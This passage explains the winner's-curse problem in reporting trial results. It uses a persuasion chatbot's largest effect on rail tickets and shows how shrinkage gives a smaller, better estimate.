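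Readers can also mistake the best case for a typical one. The claim "Chatbot shifts views by up to 14 points" is true of Tern only for rail tickets. Even there, 14.2 pp is probably too high, because it is the largest of 12 noisy estimates. About 64% of the variation between the 12 results is real, so a better estimate is 8.0 + 0.64 × 6.2, or about 12 pp. The same correction applies to times of day. If the largest effect in a trial of 12 different hours is at 11 pm, the true effect at that hour is probably smaller than estimated, and the effect at a typical hour is smaller still.
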